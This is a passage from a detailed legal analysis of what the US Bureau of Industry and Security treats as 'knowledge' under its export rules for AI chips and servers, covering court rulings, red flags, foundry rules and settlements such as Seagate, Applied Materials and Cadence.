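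FedEx lost again in the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). Judge Millett noted that the 2018 export statute requires willfulness for criminal aiding and abetting but specifies no state of mind for the civil version. A version of the regulation in force by 1954 had included the word "knowingly", but Commerce removed it decades before Congress preserved the existing regulations in the 2018 act. *Iran Air* had already allowed strict liability for "causing" a violation, and aiding and abetting appear in the same list of verbs. FedEx replied that aiding and abetting had a settled meaning in tort law, but the court found that some states required actual knowledge while others accepted recklessness or less.

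The decision seriously weakens the idea that ignorance protects a seller. If a Japanese buyer unlawfully resells servers to Shenzhen, BIS could charge the server maker with aiding the resale without proving knowledge, but it would have to show that the original sale counted as aid. FedEx had carried the goods to the forbidden recipients itself, and the court did not explain how remote a helper can be and still be liable.

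The server maker could use one of the D.C. Circuit's own arguments against BIS. The court stressed that Congress had required knowledge in a neighboring provision, which forbids selling or transporting an item with knowledge of a violation connected with it. If any ordinary sale before an illegal resale counted as aiding it, Congress would have had little reason to require knowledge there. This argument seems stronger for a manufacturer several steps away from the resale than for a distributor that arranged delivery to a Chinese freight forwarder.

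In a footnote justifying strict liability, the court also quoted a 1943 Supreme Court decision about placing risk on those who have "the opportunity of informing themselves". This reasoning makes sellers liable for failing to find out about a problem, though it does not create a duty to investigate. BIS's penalty guidelines, which the court quoted, provide that cases of simple negligence may often end with a warning letter or no action.

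### Why judges seldom interpret the definition

FedEx's lawsuit also shows how hard it is to get a court to review BIS's reading of the EAR. Companies normally challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, as Epsilon did. But section 4821(a) of the 2018 export statute excludes the Commerce Department's export-control functions from that act's judicial review provisions, with exceptions that did not help FedEx. The earlier statute let a penalized company appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 15 days, as Iran Air did.

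FedEx therefore had to argue that Commerce had acted entirely outside its powers. Such a claim succeeds only if the agency violated a clear and specific command from Congress, and an ordinary legal mistake is not enough. The D.C. Circuit called this kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass". The court held only that Commerce had not plainly exceeded its authority, and did not decide whether strict liability was the best reading of the statute. Judge Henderson agreed with the result but did not join the opinion.

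A similar lawsuit over section 772.1 would probably fail whichever reading BIS adopted. The text gives some support to both the subjective and the objective reading, so a company would struggle to show that BIS had defied a clear command by choosing either one. The company also could not count on the kind of review that required OFAC to explain why it had disregarded Epsilon's emails.

Settlements keep other disputes away from judges. FedEx gave up the right to seek judicial review in both of its agreements. The 2017 charges alleged that FedEx "knew or should have known" about the weakness in its software, although the offense did not require knowledge. No judge had to decide whether "should have known" counted as knowledge under the EAR, because FedEx settled and its later lawsuit raised a different question.

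Judges do hear criminal cases, but a jury deciding whether a defendant knew his conduct was unlawful may have little need for a precise reading of section 772.1. Evidence that he falsified documents to hide a shipment to China is likely to also prove that he knew where the goods were going.

A company that contests a civil charge inside the Commerce Department has a better chance on the facts than on the law. In *Dart v. United States*, an administrative law judge heard five days of evidence and found that an exporter did not know he needed a license. A senior official reversed the finding in a one-page order, fined the exporter $150,000 and banned him from exporting for 15 years. The D.C. Circuit threw out that decision in 1988. When it discussed the case in *Iran Air*, it confirmed that the head of the agency could overrule an administrative judge on the law but not on findings of fact.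 It decided both cases under the earlier statute. If the same rule applies today, BIS can decide what "knowledge" means, but it would have difficulty overturning a finding that a sales manager did not realize where the servers were going.

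## 2022 to 2025: chip rules that add duties to investigate

BIS kept the same definition of knowledge when it began restricting AI chips in 2022. A seller still has knowledge only if it is aware of a fact or of a high probability of it. But BIS increased the number of facts a chip seller has to deal with before shipping. It published red flags for the chip industry, wrote to companies about particular customers, and required foundries to treat some chips as restricted until they could show otherwise. Some of these measures are binding and others are guidance, but BIS often writes both in the same mandatory language.

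### Seventeen new red flags

The "Know Your Customer" supplement had 12 red flags until 2013. BIS has since added 17:

| Added | Red flags | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 13–14 | Military and spacecraft parts |
| October 2023 | 15–19 | Customers with a past or planned role in advanced chips or supercomputers; very large chips |
| December 2024 | 20–27 | Unknown users, doubtful licenses, altered machines, successors to listed companies, mismatched or connected factories |
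| January 2025 | 28 | Cloud providers that help foreign companies train AI models |
| September 2025 | 29 | Customers partly owned by listed companies |

The older additions follow the pattern of the original list. Under red flag 13, for example, a seller should be suspicious of an order for enough parts to service a hundred aircraft if it knows that the country has only two. The order itself looks odd, as with the request for 96 servers for the 300 kW data center.

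Several of the chip flags are harder to notice. Red flag 15 applies if a customer's website or marketing said before October 7, 2022, the date of the first chip rules, that the customer could make advanced chips. BIS presumably expected companies to delete such claims afterward, so a seller may have to look at archived copies of the site. Strictly, the duty to inquire still arises only from information that comes to the firm, so a seller that has never seen the old website has not ignored anything, though a large equipment maker would find it awkward to explain why it never looked.

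Red flag 16 limits how far a seller can rely on a customer's assurances. It applies when a customer denies making advanced chips but orders equipment used mainly to make them.

BIS issued the December 2024 red flags in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Two deal with companies that reappear under new names. Red flag 24 covers a new customer whose managers or senior engineers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. Red flag 25 covers a new customer that wants a product the seller designed for a company now on that list. Carlson and Huneke's exporter, which redirected shipments to a listed customer's new subsidiary after a clean name search, might well encounter one or both flags.

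Other red flags look more like rules than warnings. Red flag 26 covers certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment if it contains at least one integrated circuit, as nearly all modern equipment does. Red flag 27 covers a factory joined by a bridge or tunnel to another that makes advanced chips. The two buildings "are treated as a single" facility unless BIS issues an advisory opinion that resolves the flag.

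That wording is hard to reconcile with the supplement's statement that its guidance does not change or interpret the EAR. BIS could answer that the statement appears in the section on the six steps, while the red flags come later under a separate heading. But BIS introduces the flags as "possible indicators" of diversion, which is a weak basis for a binding rule about buildings. The better view is that the flags remain guidance, however firmly BIS words them, and that a seller's duty to obtain a license must come from elsewhere in the EAR.

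### Unknown users and doubtful licenses

For sellers of AI hardware, red flag 21 is the most important addition. It applies to an order "for which the ultimate owner or user of the items is uncertain". BIS's example is a request to ship chipmaking equipment to a distributor that has no factory, when the supplier normally customizes or installs the equipment for its user. The distributor can't be the user, so the seller doesn't know who will use the equipment.

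A gap in the seller's information is enough to raise red flag 21, whereas most of the older flags required the seller to notice something odd. BIS adds that the flag matters particularly for goods whose user a seller would typically know, and it names advanced computing items among them. This is a fair description of large AI servers, which need so much power and cooling that the maker often deals with the site directly, but a shop selling a single graphics card is much less likely to know who will use it.

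BIS still tells sellers that they need not ask questions when there are no red flags. But if a server maker sells 96 machines through a distributor and does not know who will run them, that is now a red flag, and the seller must ask. Sellers therefore have little freedom left not to ask who will use a large order of AI servers. They still have no general duty to ask about other matters, such as the user's finances or other suppliers.

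As with the older flags, failing to resolve this one is evidence of knowledge, not a violation in itself.

Red flag 22 concerns goods that may have reached their current owner unlawfully. Suppose a company in Shenzhen asks a server maker to repair a machine containing chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which are more powerful than the H200. The server maker has no record of a license. BIS reviews applications to send such chips to China with a presumption of denial, so probably no one obtained one. The server maker can infer this from published policy and the address on the repair request.

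BIS warns that a seller in this position risks violating section 764.2(e), which forbids servicing an item with knowledge of a violation connected with it. The warning fits the definition of knowledge, because BIS would almost certainly have refused a license, and that suggests a high probability that the export was illegal. The inference is weaker for an H200, since BIS began reviewing those applications case by case in January 2026. In either case, the server maker can ask the owner for the license, which an owner that has one should be able to produce easily.

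Red flag 23 extends the same concern to machines that a third party has upgraded after delivery. Together, the two flags make a hardware company's repair desk part of its export compliance.

### Can BIS blame a seller with a flag it wrote later?

Exporters have long worried that red flags will be used to blame them in hindsight. In 2004 a coalition of trade associations warned that investigators could find an ignored flag in nearly any sale. The list of red flags is now more than twice as long, and BIS often writes a new one after learning how a diversion worked. Facts that seemed ordinary to a salesperson can then look incriminating to an investigator who knows the goods were diverted.

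Suppose a server maker sold to a distributor in March 2024 without learning who the user was, and BIS opens an investigation in 2026. Because BIS didn't publish red flag 21 until December 2024, it can't argue that the server maker ignored a published warning. BIS could still argue that the list was never exhaustive and that a missing user was already suspicious. The server maker has a good reply, because knowledge depends on what it was aware of when it shipped. If BIS took until December to spell out that a missing user is a red flag, that may not have been obvious in March.

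That reply is unconvincing for sales made after publication, at least from companies that follow the Federal Register. BIS can reasonably argue that publishing a flag is fairer to honest sellers than leaving them to guess what investigators will look for. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the eight flags of December 2024 as tools that help exporters identify and reduce risk. BIS calls industry a "front line of defense", says it wants to minimize the burden, and gives telephone numbers for exporters who are unsure whether they have encountered a red flag.

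The complaint about hindsight is strongest when a seller does not know what evidence will resolve a flag. A server maker worried about an unknown user, for example, does not know whether BIS will accept a name, a signed certificate or only a site visit, and BIS can always say afterward that the seller should have asked for one more document. The complaint is weaker for a supplier worried about a connected factory, because BIS has said that an advisory opinion will settle the matter.

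### Letters that tell a company what it knows

BIS can also impose a license requirement by writing to a company directly, which avoids arguments about what the company knew. On August 26, 2022, six weeks before the first chip rules, it informed Nvidia that the A100 and the forthcoming H100 would need a license for China and Russia. In April 2025 it did the same for the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within the published limits.

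These were is-informed letters. Many sections of part 744 let BIS impose a license requirement by notifying a company individually, and an official may do so orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. After April 2025, the license requirement for Nvidia's H20 applied whether or not Nvidia had reason to suspect its customers.

An individual notice binds only the company that receives it. Nvidia's letter did not bind a server maker that had not received one, although the server maker could read about it in Nvidia's public filings. In October 2022, BIS published general rules that covered the A100 and H100 for all companies. Even without a letter, a company needs a license if it has knowledge of a prohibited use.

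In July 2024 BIS published guidance on the different notices it sends and on what it expects of the companies that receive them:

| Notice | What BIS tells the company | What the company should do | Does it create a license requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier list letter | The names of foreign parties that BIS links to diversion | Investigate further before dealing with them | No |
| Project Guardian request | Goods or buyers to watch for | Look out for suspicious orders and contact BIS | No |
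| Red-flag letter | A particular customer may have sent similar goods on unlawfully | Resolve the concern before selling to that customer again | No |
| Is-informed letter | Specified sales need a license | Stop those sales and apply for one | Yes |

In a red-flag letter, BIS says only that diversion may have happened, so the letter alone does not give a company knowledge of diversion. It does establish that the company had a red flag. If a server maker files the letter away and ships the next order as usual, BIS has a simple case that the company consciously disregarded a known fact. Arguing that the letter went to the legal department and the sales team never saw it would not help much, because BIS tells companies to bring such information to the people who can stop a sale.

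A company that receives a red-flag letter can still investigate and find a good explanation. When Epsilon, the car-stereo wholesaler, kept selling after a cautionary letter, the D.C. Circuit faulted Treasury for ignoring evidence of an innocent explanation. A company in this position therefore has good reason to record what it asked and learned.

The weakness of BIS's letters is that other sellers don't see them, so a buyer that loses one supplier can go to a competitor that hasn't received one. In its July 2024 guidance, BIS also recommended that exporters check customers, even when nothing seems wrong, against a public database from the Trade Integrity Project, a private effort to identify companies that have supplied Russia with sensitive goods. No regulation requires this search, but if a seller finds its customer in the database, that is a red flag.

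### Guidance for banks and AI companies

BIS went further in October 2024, when it told banks how to avoid breaching General Prohibition Ten. According to Davis Polk's *BIS guidance expands export control compliance expectations for financial institutions* (2024), BIS expects banks to investigate new customers and, where the risk justifies it, their customers' customers. It also expects them to review past transactions for red flags and resolve any they find before handling more business with the same parties.

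For cross-border payments likely to involve exports, BIS recommends that banks check the parties against certain restricted lists in real time. If a name matches, the bank should decline the payment unless it can establish that the transaction is lawful. BIS does not expect banks to ask for the names of additional parties.

Davis Polk accepts that banks are liable under the prohibition only for knowing participation. But it criticizes BIS for interpreting knowledge so broadly that the prohibition has, in effect, become a duty to screen and investigate. In one example, a bank may "presumptively" have knowledge if a customer refuses to provide requested information and later transactions violate the EAR. BIS is more careful in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, where it warns only of a risk.

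The criticism is legally sound. BIS can't create a presumption of knowledge through guidance when the regulation requires awareness of a high probability, and a customer may refuse to answer for many reasons. But the criticism is less useful as advice to a bank. If a bank lends $200 million for a data center's servers, asks who will use them and gets no answer, it is in roughly the same position as the distributor whose reseller calls its end user confidential. Even without a presumption, a judge might find on those facts that the bank had the required awareness.

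Reporting a violation to BIS is still voluntary, but Davis Polk notes that under a September 2024 rule, a deliberate decision not to disclose one counts as an aggravating factor. A bank or seller that reviews its past transactions and finds a violation must therefore choose between reporting itself and risking a larger penalty. This gives companies more reason not to look, even though BIS warns them against self-blinding.

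BIS's May 2025 guidance on AI chips used the existing definition in two ways. One document covered training AI models for companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS advised that a chip seller or cloud provider may need a license if it has knowledge that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This advice applied existing end-use controls, and a provider that knew only that its customer was Chinese did not have the required knowledge.

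The other document covered chips made for Chinese designers and named three of Huawei's Ascend processors. BIS said such chips had probably been made or exported in violation of the EAR, so anyone who bought, used or serviced them risked breaching General Prohibition Ten. The guidance works like a red-flag letter addressed to everyone. A data-center operator in Malaysia may not have known how Huawei obtained its chips, but after reading the guidance it can hardly deny being aware of a probable violation. It can still dispute that a violation occurred, because BIS's belief isn't proof.

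### Foundries must show that a chip is not restricted

Foundries have more information about a chip than almost anyone because they have its design, but they may not know what it is for. BIS first addressed this in October 2023 with red flag 19. It applies when a foundry has knowledge that it is making a chip for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the chip will go into a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Most leading AI chips use this memory, which feeds data to a processor very quickly.

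BIS gives foundries two ways to count the transistors on a die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuit. They can multiply the transistor density of the manufacturing process by the die's area, or they can use standard software to estimate the number from the design file. For example, if a die measures 600 square millimeters and the process fits 90 million transistors into each square millimeter, the first method gives 54 billion, which is over the limit. If the software estimates 42 billion, the foundry can rely on that figure instead.

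The transistor count can miss chiplets made by different foundries. Chiplets are smaller dies that designers often combine in one package. A foundry that knows its chiplet will be packaged with others must add up the transistors in all the chiplets it makes for that package, but it need not count those made by another foundry. Two chiplets of 28 billion transistors each would count as 56 billion if one foundry made both, but if two foundries made one each, neither foundry's count would reach the limit.

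In January 2025 BIS replaced a test based on suspicion with a binding presumption about logic chips made with processes of 16 or 14 nanometers and below, which include most advanced processors. BIS presumes that such a chip belongs in the most tightly controlled class and that its designer intended or marketed it for data centers. Unless the foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption, it needs a license, even if it suspected nothing.

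The original rule offered three ways out. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, sets them out:

- The designer has approved or authorized status with the US government.
- The foundry verifies for itself that the chip is below the limit.
- A packaging company approved by BIS verifies that the finished chip has fewer transistors than the threshold, normally 30 billion.

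Smaller designers without approved status mostly relied on the two kinds of verification. BIS has approved 24 packaging companies, six of them South Korean. The 42-billion-transistor chip would have passed the red flag 19 test but would fail this one, which an ordinary phone processor with 9 billion transistors would pass.

BIS said the rule responded to public requests for more due diligence procedures and would help foundries comply with the EAR. This is plausible, because a foundry that counts 9 billion transistors on a chip has a definite answer, while one with only a general duty to be suspicious can never be sure it has investigated enough. But the rule also puts the burden of proof on the foundry. If it can't establish what the chip is, it must apply for a license, even if BIS couldn't establish it either.

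이 reports that in November 2026 BIS ended both kinds of verification for designers located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 (which include China and Russia), Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers can now use only approved or authorized status. According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese-funded companies from setting up shell firms in Southeast Asia and splitting AI chips into parts that fall below the threshold.

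The change reaches well beyond AI chips. In *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, Morales (2026) points to chips for phones, televisions and cars, and writes that foundries can no longer rely on the specifications a customer gives them. But foundries had largely lost that option in January 2025. The November change removed their right to rely on their own measurements. For example, a Chinese designer's phone chip with 9 billion transistors now needs a license even if the foundry has verified the count itself.

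The Taiwanese foundry TSMC immediately halted affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer gets a US license, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Those customers can generally still use older 28- and 40-nanometer processes, but without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. The approved designers include Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, but no company from mainland China.

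TSMC also told staff to look more closely at where customers operate, who their parents and major shareholders are, which packaging companies they use and how their goods travel. According to The Straits Times, the checks cover orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan as well as Southeast Asia. The checks follow from the rule, whose result now depends on where the designer's ultimate parent is, so a foundry has to investigate the company more than the chip. If a foundry accepts a Singaporean address without asking whether the parent is in California or Shanghai, it can't tell which routes under the rule are open to it.

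### When a listed company owns part of the customer

Until September 2025, an Entity List restriction generally covered only the company BIS had named. A legally separate subsidiary fell outside it, though its connection to the listed company was a reason for suspicion. BIS then issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends the restrictions to any entity at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies (BIS, 2025). International Trade Insights (2025) traces the rule to Treasury's "50 percent rule", which has long extended sanctions in the same way.

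Stakes held by different listed companies are added together. If one owns 30 percent of a server buyer and another owns 25 percent, the buyer is restricted because the total is 55 percent. Indirect stakes can count for more than their economic value. Suppose a listed company owns half of a holding company, which owns half of the buyer. The listed company's economic share of the buyer is only 25 percent, but its stake in the holding company makes the holding company restricted too. The holding company's full 50 percent stake therefore counts, and the buyer is restricted.

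Red flag 29 applies when a seller has knowledge that a foreign party to the sale has at least one listed owner, or an owner restricted because of its own ownership. The seller then has "an affirmative duty to determine the percentage" those owners hold. If it can't, it must obtain any license that would be required for the owner, unless an exception is available. Chip sellers might often be unable to determine the percentage when the customer is a private company in a country with closed share registers.

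BIS states a duty to investigate more plainly in red flag 29 than in any other red flag. Honest uncertainty normally protects a seller, but under red flag 29, uncertainty about what percentage of a customer listed companies own counts against the seller. A server maker should not ship without a license if it knows that a listed company holds 10 percent of its customer and can't identify the owners of the other 90 percent.

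The duty still arises only if the seller already knows that its customer has a listed owner. Red flag 29 does not require the seller to find out whether there is one. If it were the only rule, sellers that know less about their customers would have an advantage. A server maker that has never seen a customer's list of shareholders has no percentage to determine, while a more careful competitor that obtained the list may face weeks of research.

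The ownership rule reduces that reward because it restricts the buyer automatically, regardless of what the seller knows. A seller that shipped without knowing who owned the buyer would have to rely on the disputed word "knowingly" in General Prohibition Five. Sellers therefore have a strong incentive to research every buyer's owners, even though no provision explicitly requires it.

None of this is currently in force. BIS suspended the rule and red flag 29 from November 10, 2025, initially for one year. Days before the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce. On November 9, 2026, China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months, citing the latest round of trade talks, according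 to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

Whether a chip seller has to trace its customers' shareholders therefore depends partly on a trade negotiation. If BIS does nothing more, the rule and the red flag return when the suspension ends in January. Until then, a seller that learns of a listed shareholder has no duty under red flag 29 to calculate ownership percentages, but it still needs a license if it thinks the shareholder will very probably end up with the servers.

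## Settlements and prosecutions: what the government has treated as knowledge

Most companies settle when BIS accuses them of breaking the EAR, so its charging letters and settlement orders are the best evidence of what it treats as knowledge in practice. But a charging letter contains only allegations, and a company may accept them to end the case rather than because it agrees with BIS about the law. The allegations in an indictment are also unproven until a defendant pleads guilty or a jury convicts.

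Five BIS settlements, none of them with a maker of AI chips or servers, show the range:

| Company | BIS penalty | Charges that allege knowledge | Charges that don't | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifier Research (2013) | $500,000, all suspended | 1 | 50 | Neither admitted nor denied |
| Unisol (2016) | $250,000, of which $100,000 suspended | 5 | 0 | Agreed to the allegations, according to a lawyer's account |
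| Seagate (2023) | $300 million | 0 | 429 | Admitted the conduct |
| Cadence (2025) | $95.3 million | 58 | 3 | Admitted the conduct |
| Applied Materials (2026) | $252.5 million | 0 | 56 | Admitted the conduct |

### Amplifier Research and the employee who hid the violations

Amplifier Research, a Pennsylvania manufacturer, left its export licensing to one man, who was both export coordinator and shipping manager. Nobody else at the company had access to the government's electronic licensing systems. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Amplifier Research Corporation*, the company made 50 unlicensed exports between 2008 and 2011, sending amplifiers worth $2.98 million to China, India, Russia and six other places. The coordinator told investigators that he had routinely approved shipments once the company had applied for a license, without waiting to receive it. He also falsified shipping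 papers. According to Export Law Blog, he lied to colleagues about the licenses, and a federal judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

BIS charged the 50 exports under section 764.2(a), which does not require knowledge. It added a 51st charge, that Amplifier Research itself had acted with knowledge. BIS reasoned that the company had dealt with its licensing system since 1999 and had obtained licenses for some of the same models, so it "knew or had reason to know" that the amplifiers needed licenses. BIS also argued that the coordinator's concealment showed he was aware of the requirement.

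The licensing history proves that Amplifier Research knew the products required licenses, but BIS also had to show that the company knew the licenses were missing. A manager may know that a product requires a license and still believe that the company has one, especially if the person in charge of licenses says so. BIS therefore had to attribute the coordinator's knowledge to his employer.

Export Law Blog objected that neither the definition of knowledge nor section 764.2 explains when a company knows something. It argued that the company should have been liable for a knowing violation only if senior managers had ignored red flags. A reader replied that failing to audit the coordinator might count as willful avoidance of facts. That seems wrong, because managers who trust a specialist and never check his work may be careless without having any idea what an audit would find. BIS mentioned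 the lack of audits only in describing how the 50 exports happened, and did not rely on it for the knowledge charge.

BIS has a better argument, which is that the law ordinarily treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in doing their jobs, and licensing was the coordinator's job. Courts often make an exception for an employee who acts entirely against the company's interests, but the coordinator's shortcuts let Amplifier Research complete nearly $3 million in sales. The charge was harsh but defensible. A server maker in the same position could not expect to avoid a knowledge charge just because its export manager had deceived everyone else.

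The penalty was much lighter than the charge. The agreement was dated December 27, 2013, according to *BIS Orders Company to Conduct External Audit in Settlement* (Koenig and Sitkowski, 2014). Amplifier Research had reported the violations itself and cooperated with a criminal investigation, and BIS suspended the whole $500,000 for two years, to be waived if the company committed no further violations. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it promised not to deny them publicly, so its silence since then is not evidence of whether BIS was right.

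### Unisol and the unanswered warning

The coordinator at Amplifier Research certainly knew what he was doing, but it is less clear that anyone at Unisol International, a Miami company, did. BIS accused Unisol of five violations in 2012 and 2013, according to its *Order Relating to Unisol International*.

In *Yet Another U.S. Exporter Penalized for Unlicensed Exports*, the lawyer Thompson describes how Unisol supplied thermal imaging cameras to another company, which tried to ship similar ones to Ecuador. The US government intercepted the shipment, and the other company warned Unisol that the cameras needed an export license. Unisol went ahead with its own sales to Ecuador, Mexico and Venezuela without licenses.

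BIS charged all five sales as knowing violations, although it could presumably have charged them as unlicensed exports without proving knowledge. Its evidence of knowledge was the warning, but BIS did not say in the charging letter whether anyone at Unisol had read it.

Thompson thinks the definition of knowledge arguably covers the case either way. If Unisol read the warning, it knew the camera's control status, and if it ignored the warning, it willfully avoided a fact. The first argument is convincing, because a company that learns from its own customer that the government has just seized the same product, and then does nothing, has consciously disregarded something important.

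The second half is true only if somebody had some idea of what the message said. A sales manager who sees the subject line and deletes the email has avoided a fact on purpose. But if the message went to a former employee's inbox, nobody at Unisol was aware of anything, and treating the company as knowing would amount to a negligence standard. BIS may have had evidence on this point that it left out of the charging letter, but because Unisol settled, BIS never had to produce any.

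Thompson goes further, proposing that exporters consider all the facts "reasonably available to them", such as the export classifications that many manufacturers post on their websites. He concedes that BIS might not be able to sustain a knowledge charge against an exporter that failed to do so. The advice is still sound because an exporter that overlooks a published classification may be strictly liable for the unlicensed sale.

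For AI hardware, the nearest equivalent of Unisol's warning would be an email from a competitor reporting that a reseller's servers had turned up in Shenzhen. The competitor may have its own motives, and the report may be false, but under the "Know Your Customer" guidance the firm has to check out the information it receives. A server maker that can't show what it did with the email would struggle to argue that nobody had read it.

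### "Reason to know" when BIS sets the penalty

BIS also uses "reason to know" after it has established a violation. Its *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* (supplement No. 1 to part 766 of the EAR) lists the factors that its enforcement office considers when it settles a case, including how much the seller knew. If the seller had no actual knowledge of the conduct, officials consider whether it should reasonably have known that the conduct "would or might take place", based on "all readily available information and with the exercise of reasonable due diligence".

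This is a far lower threshold than the one in section 772.1. It covers information that the seller never had but could easily have found, and it requires only that a violation "might" happen, whereas the definition of knowledge requires awareness of a high probability. BIS states that these factors do not alter the definition or section 764.2(e). On the subjective reading, the same three words therefore have a narrower meaning when BIS has to prove knowledge than when it sets a penalty. A defendant could cite this contrast to support the subjective reading, but BIS may have included the disclaimer only to avoid reopening an old argument.

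The practical effect is clearest in a strict-liability case, such as the Texas server maker's sale to a Japanese company with a parent in Shanghai. If the buyer names its parent on its website, BIS can treat the seller as having had reason to know and seek a larger penalty, even though no rule required the seller to check the website.

When officials set the size of a penalty under the guidelines, they also consider who knew, concentrating on supervisors and managers in the relevant business unit and on senior officers. This partly answers Export Law Blog's complaint about Amplifier Research. If senior managers didn't know, officials consider whether the company had oversight meant to catch violations or whether the managers had disregarded their responsibilities.

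Officials also consider whether a company designed a business process to keep itself from knowing, or adopted it for legitimate reasons and it happened to have that effect. This factor fits the sales director who removed the installation site from the order form. BIS's *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings*, the full text of part 766, also lists the quality of the company's compliance program, the steps it took after discovering the violation, and whether BIS would probably have granted a license. The license factor would not help a seller of top-grade AI chips to China.

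These factors apply to settlements, and BIS says they give a company no right to particular terms. They still come close to imposing a duty to investigate on any seller that might violate the EAR by accident, which includes every large exporter.

### Seagate and Applied Materials: large penalties without a knowledge charge

BIS's two largest penalties in this group went to companies that knew exactly who their customers were but misread the rules.

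In August 2020 BIS extended its license requirement for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, to foreign-made goods produced with certain American technology. Only three companies in the world could make hard disk drives, and two of them publicly stopped selling to Huawei. The third, Seagate, continued for another 13 months and sold Huawei about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters*, Seagate thought it had to consider only the last stage of its manufacturing, but the rule covered the whole process.

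The rule applied only when there was "knowledge" that a listed Huawei company was a party to the transaction. Seagate had signed a three-year cooperation agreement with Huawei, so its knowledge of Huawei's involvement was never in doubt. The rule did not require Seagate to know that its drives were covered.

Much of BIS's account concerns signs that Seagate might need a license to ship to Huawei. Seagate's competitors had announced that they needed licenses. In January 2021 one of its equipment suppliers notified Seagate that goods made with the supplier's machines could require a license if they were going to Huawei. Seagate kept shipping, and extended Huawei more than $1 billion in temporary credit over the next nine months.

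The supplier's notice resembles the warning to Unisol, and BIS could have used it to charge Seagate with knowledge for the sales that followed. Instead it brought all 429 charges under section 764.2(a). A real disagreement about the law may explain the choice. Export Compliance Daily reported before the settlement that Seagate had told BIS the drives were not subject to the EAR. A company that has considered a warning and rejected it for legal reasons is harder to accuse of knowing that it is breaking the law, and the strict-liability charge carries the same maximum penalty as a knowledge charge.

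Seagate's penalty was $300 million, payable over five years. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that this was more than twice the company's net profit on the sales, but it was about 27% of the sales' value, and the statute allows up to 200%.

Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, paid a smaller penalty, but it was the statutory maximum. On September 25, 2020, BIS sent the company an is-informed letter requiring a license for certain sales to SMIC, China's leading chip foundry. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December. Applied Materials had been building machines called ion implanters in Massachusetts and sending them straight to SMIC. It then began building them partly in Massachusetts, finishing them in South Korea and shipping them to SMIC from there without a license. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* covers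 56 shipments and attempted shipments worth $126 million.

The company's trade specialists believed the work in South Korea had "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign goods. That test comes from customs law and does not appear in the EAR. BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the rules and did not allege that it knew it needed a license.

Some of the evidence is hard to reconcile with an innocent mistake. The day after the is-informed letter arrived, a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan. The company was also applying for licenses to ship the same kind of equipment directly from Massachusetts while it prepared to send it through Korea. But the company could still have sincerely believed that the Korean route was lawful. It had started planning the change in spring 2020, before the letter, and its specialists had drawn up a checklist for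 their mistaken test. According to TrendForce, citing Reuters, Applied Materials said the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their own investigations without taking action.

BIS nevertheless imposed a $252.5 million penalty, twice the value of the goods. BIS says in its penalty guidelines that cases of good-faith misinterpretation often end with a warning letter or no action if there are no aggravating factors. Applied Materials was poorly placed to ask for such leniency because it had received an individual letter about this customer and had applied for more than 1,100 licenses over the years. BIS noted that the compliance staff and executives responsible no longer worked at the company.

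BIS seems to prefer strict liability charges when a company has misread the law, and knowledge charges when it can show that someone knew of a problem. At Amplifier Research and Unisol, someone knew about the license requirement itself. Applied Materials believed no license was required, so BIS would have had trouble proving that the company knew a violation was about to occur.

### Cadence: what salespeople, technicians and managers knew

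The Cadence settlement is the most useful one for a hardware seller because it concerned who a customer really was. Cadence, a California company, sells software and specialized hardware for designing chips. In February 2015 BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List, citing its work on supercomputers that the government linked to nuclear weapons. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying Central South CAD Center (CSCC), which was the university under another name. BIS didn't add that name to the Entity List until June 2022, so until then a search of the list for CSCC would have found nothing.

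According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, a Cadence subsidiary made 56 sales and loans to CSCC worth $45.3 million between 2015 and 2020. BIS charged all of them under section 764.2(e), alleging that Cadence had "reason to know" who the customer was.

The subsidiary's sales staff had the most direct evidence. They invited CSCC employees to training events in letters addressed to them at the university. One salesperson named the university twice in an expense report for meals with the customer. Three months after the Entity List designation, an employee told colleagues by email to be careful about which name they used, because the subject was "too sensitive". The street address in the customer database did not exist but differed by one syllable from an address on the university's campus.

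Technicians also learned this by visiting the site. In May 2020, engineers supervised an installation at a location their records described as the university's north gate. One technician called the location a "military based campus".

Managers and finance staff outside the subsidiary knew less. A vice president for the Asia Pacific region told colleagues that CSCC designed the TianHe supercomputers, which were the reason BIS had listed the university. In 2020, a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing" about the company in English and that a colleague could find nothing in Chinese. The finance department relied on CSCC's payment history instead, and the subsidiary exported another $15.6 million in products to CSCC.

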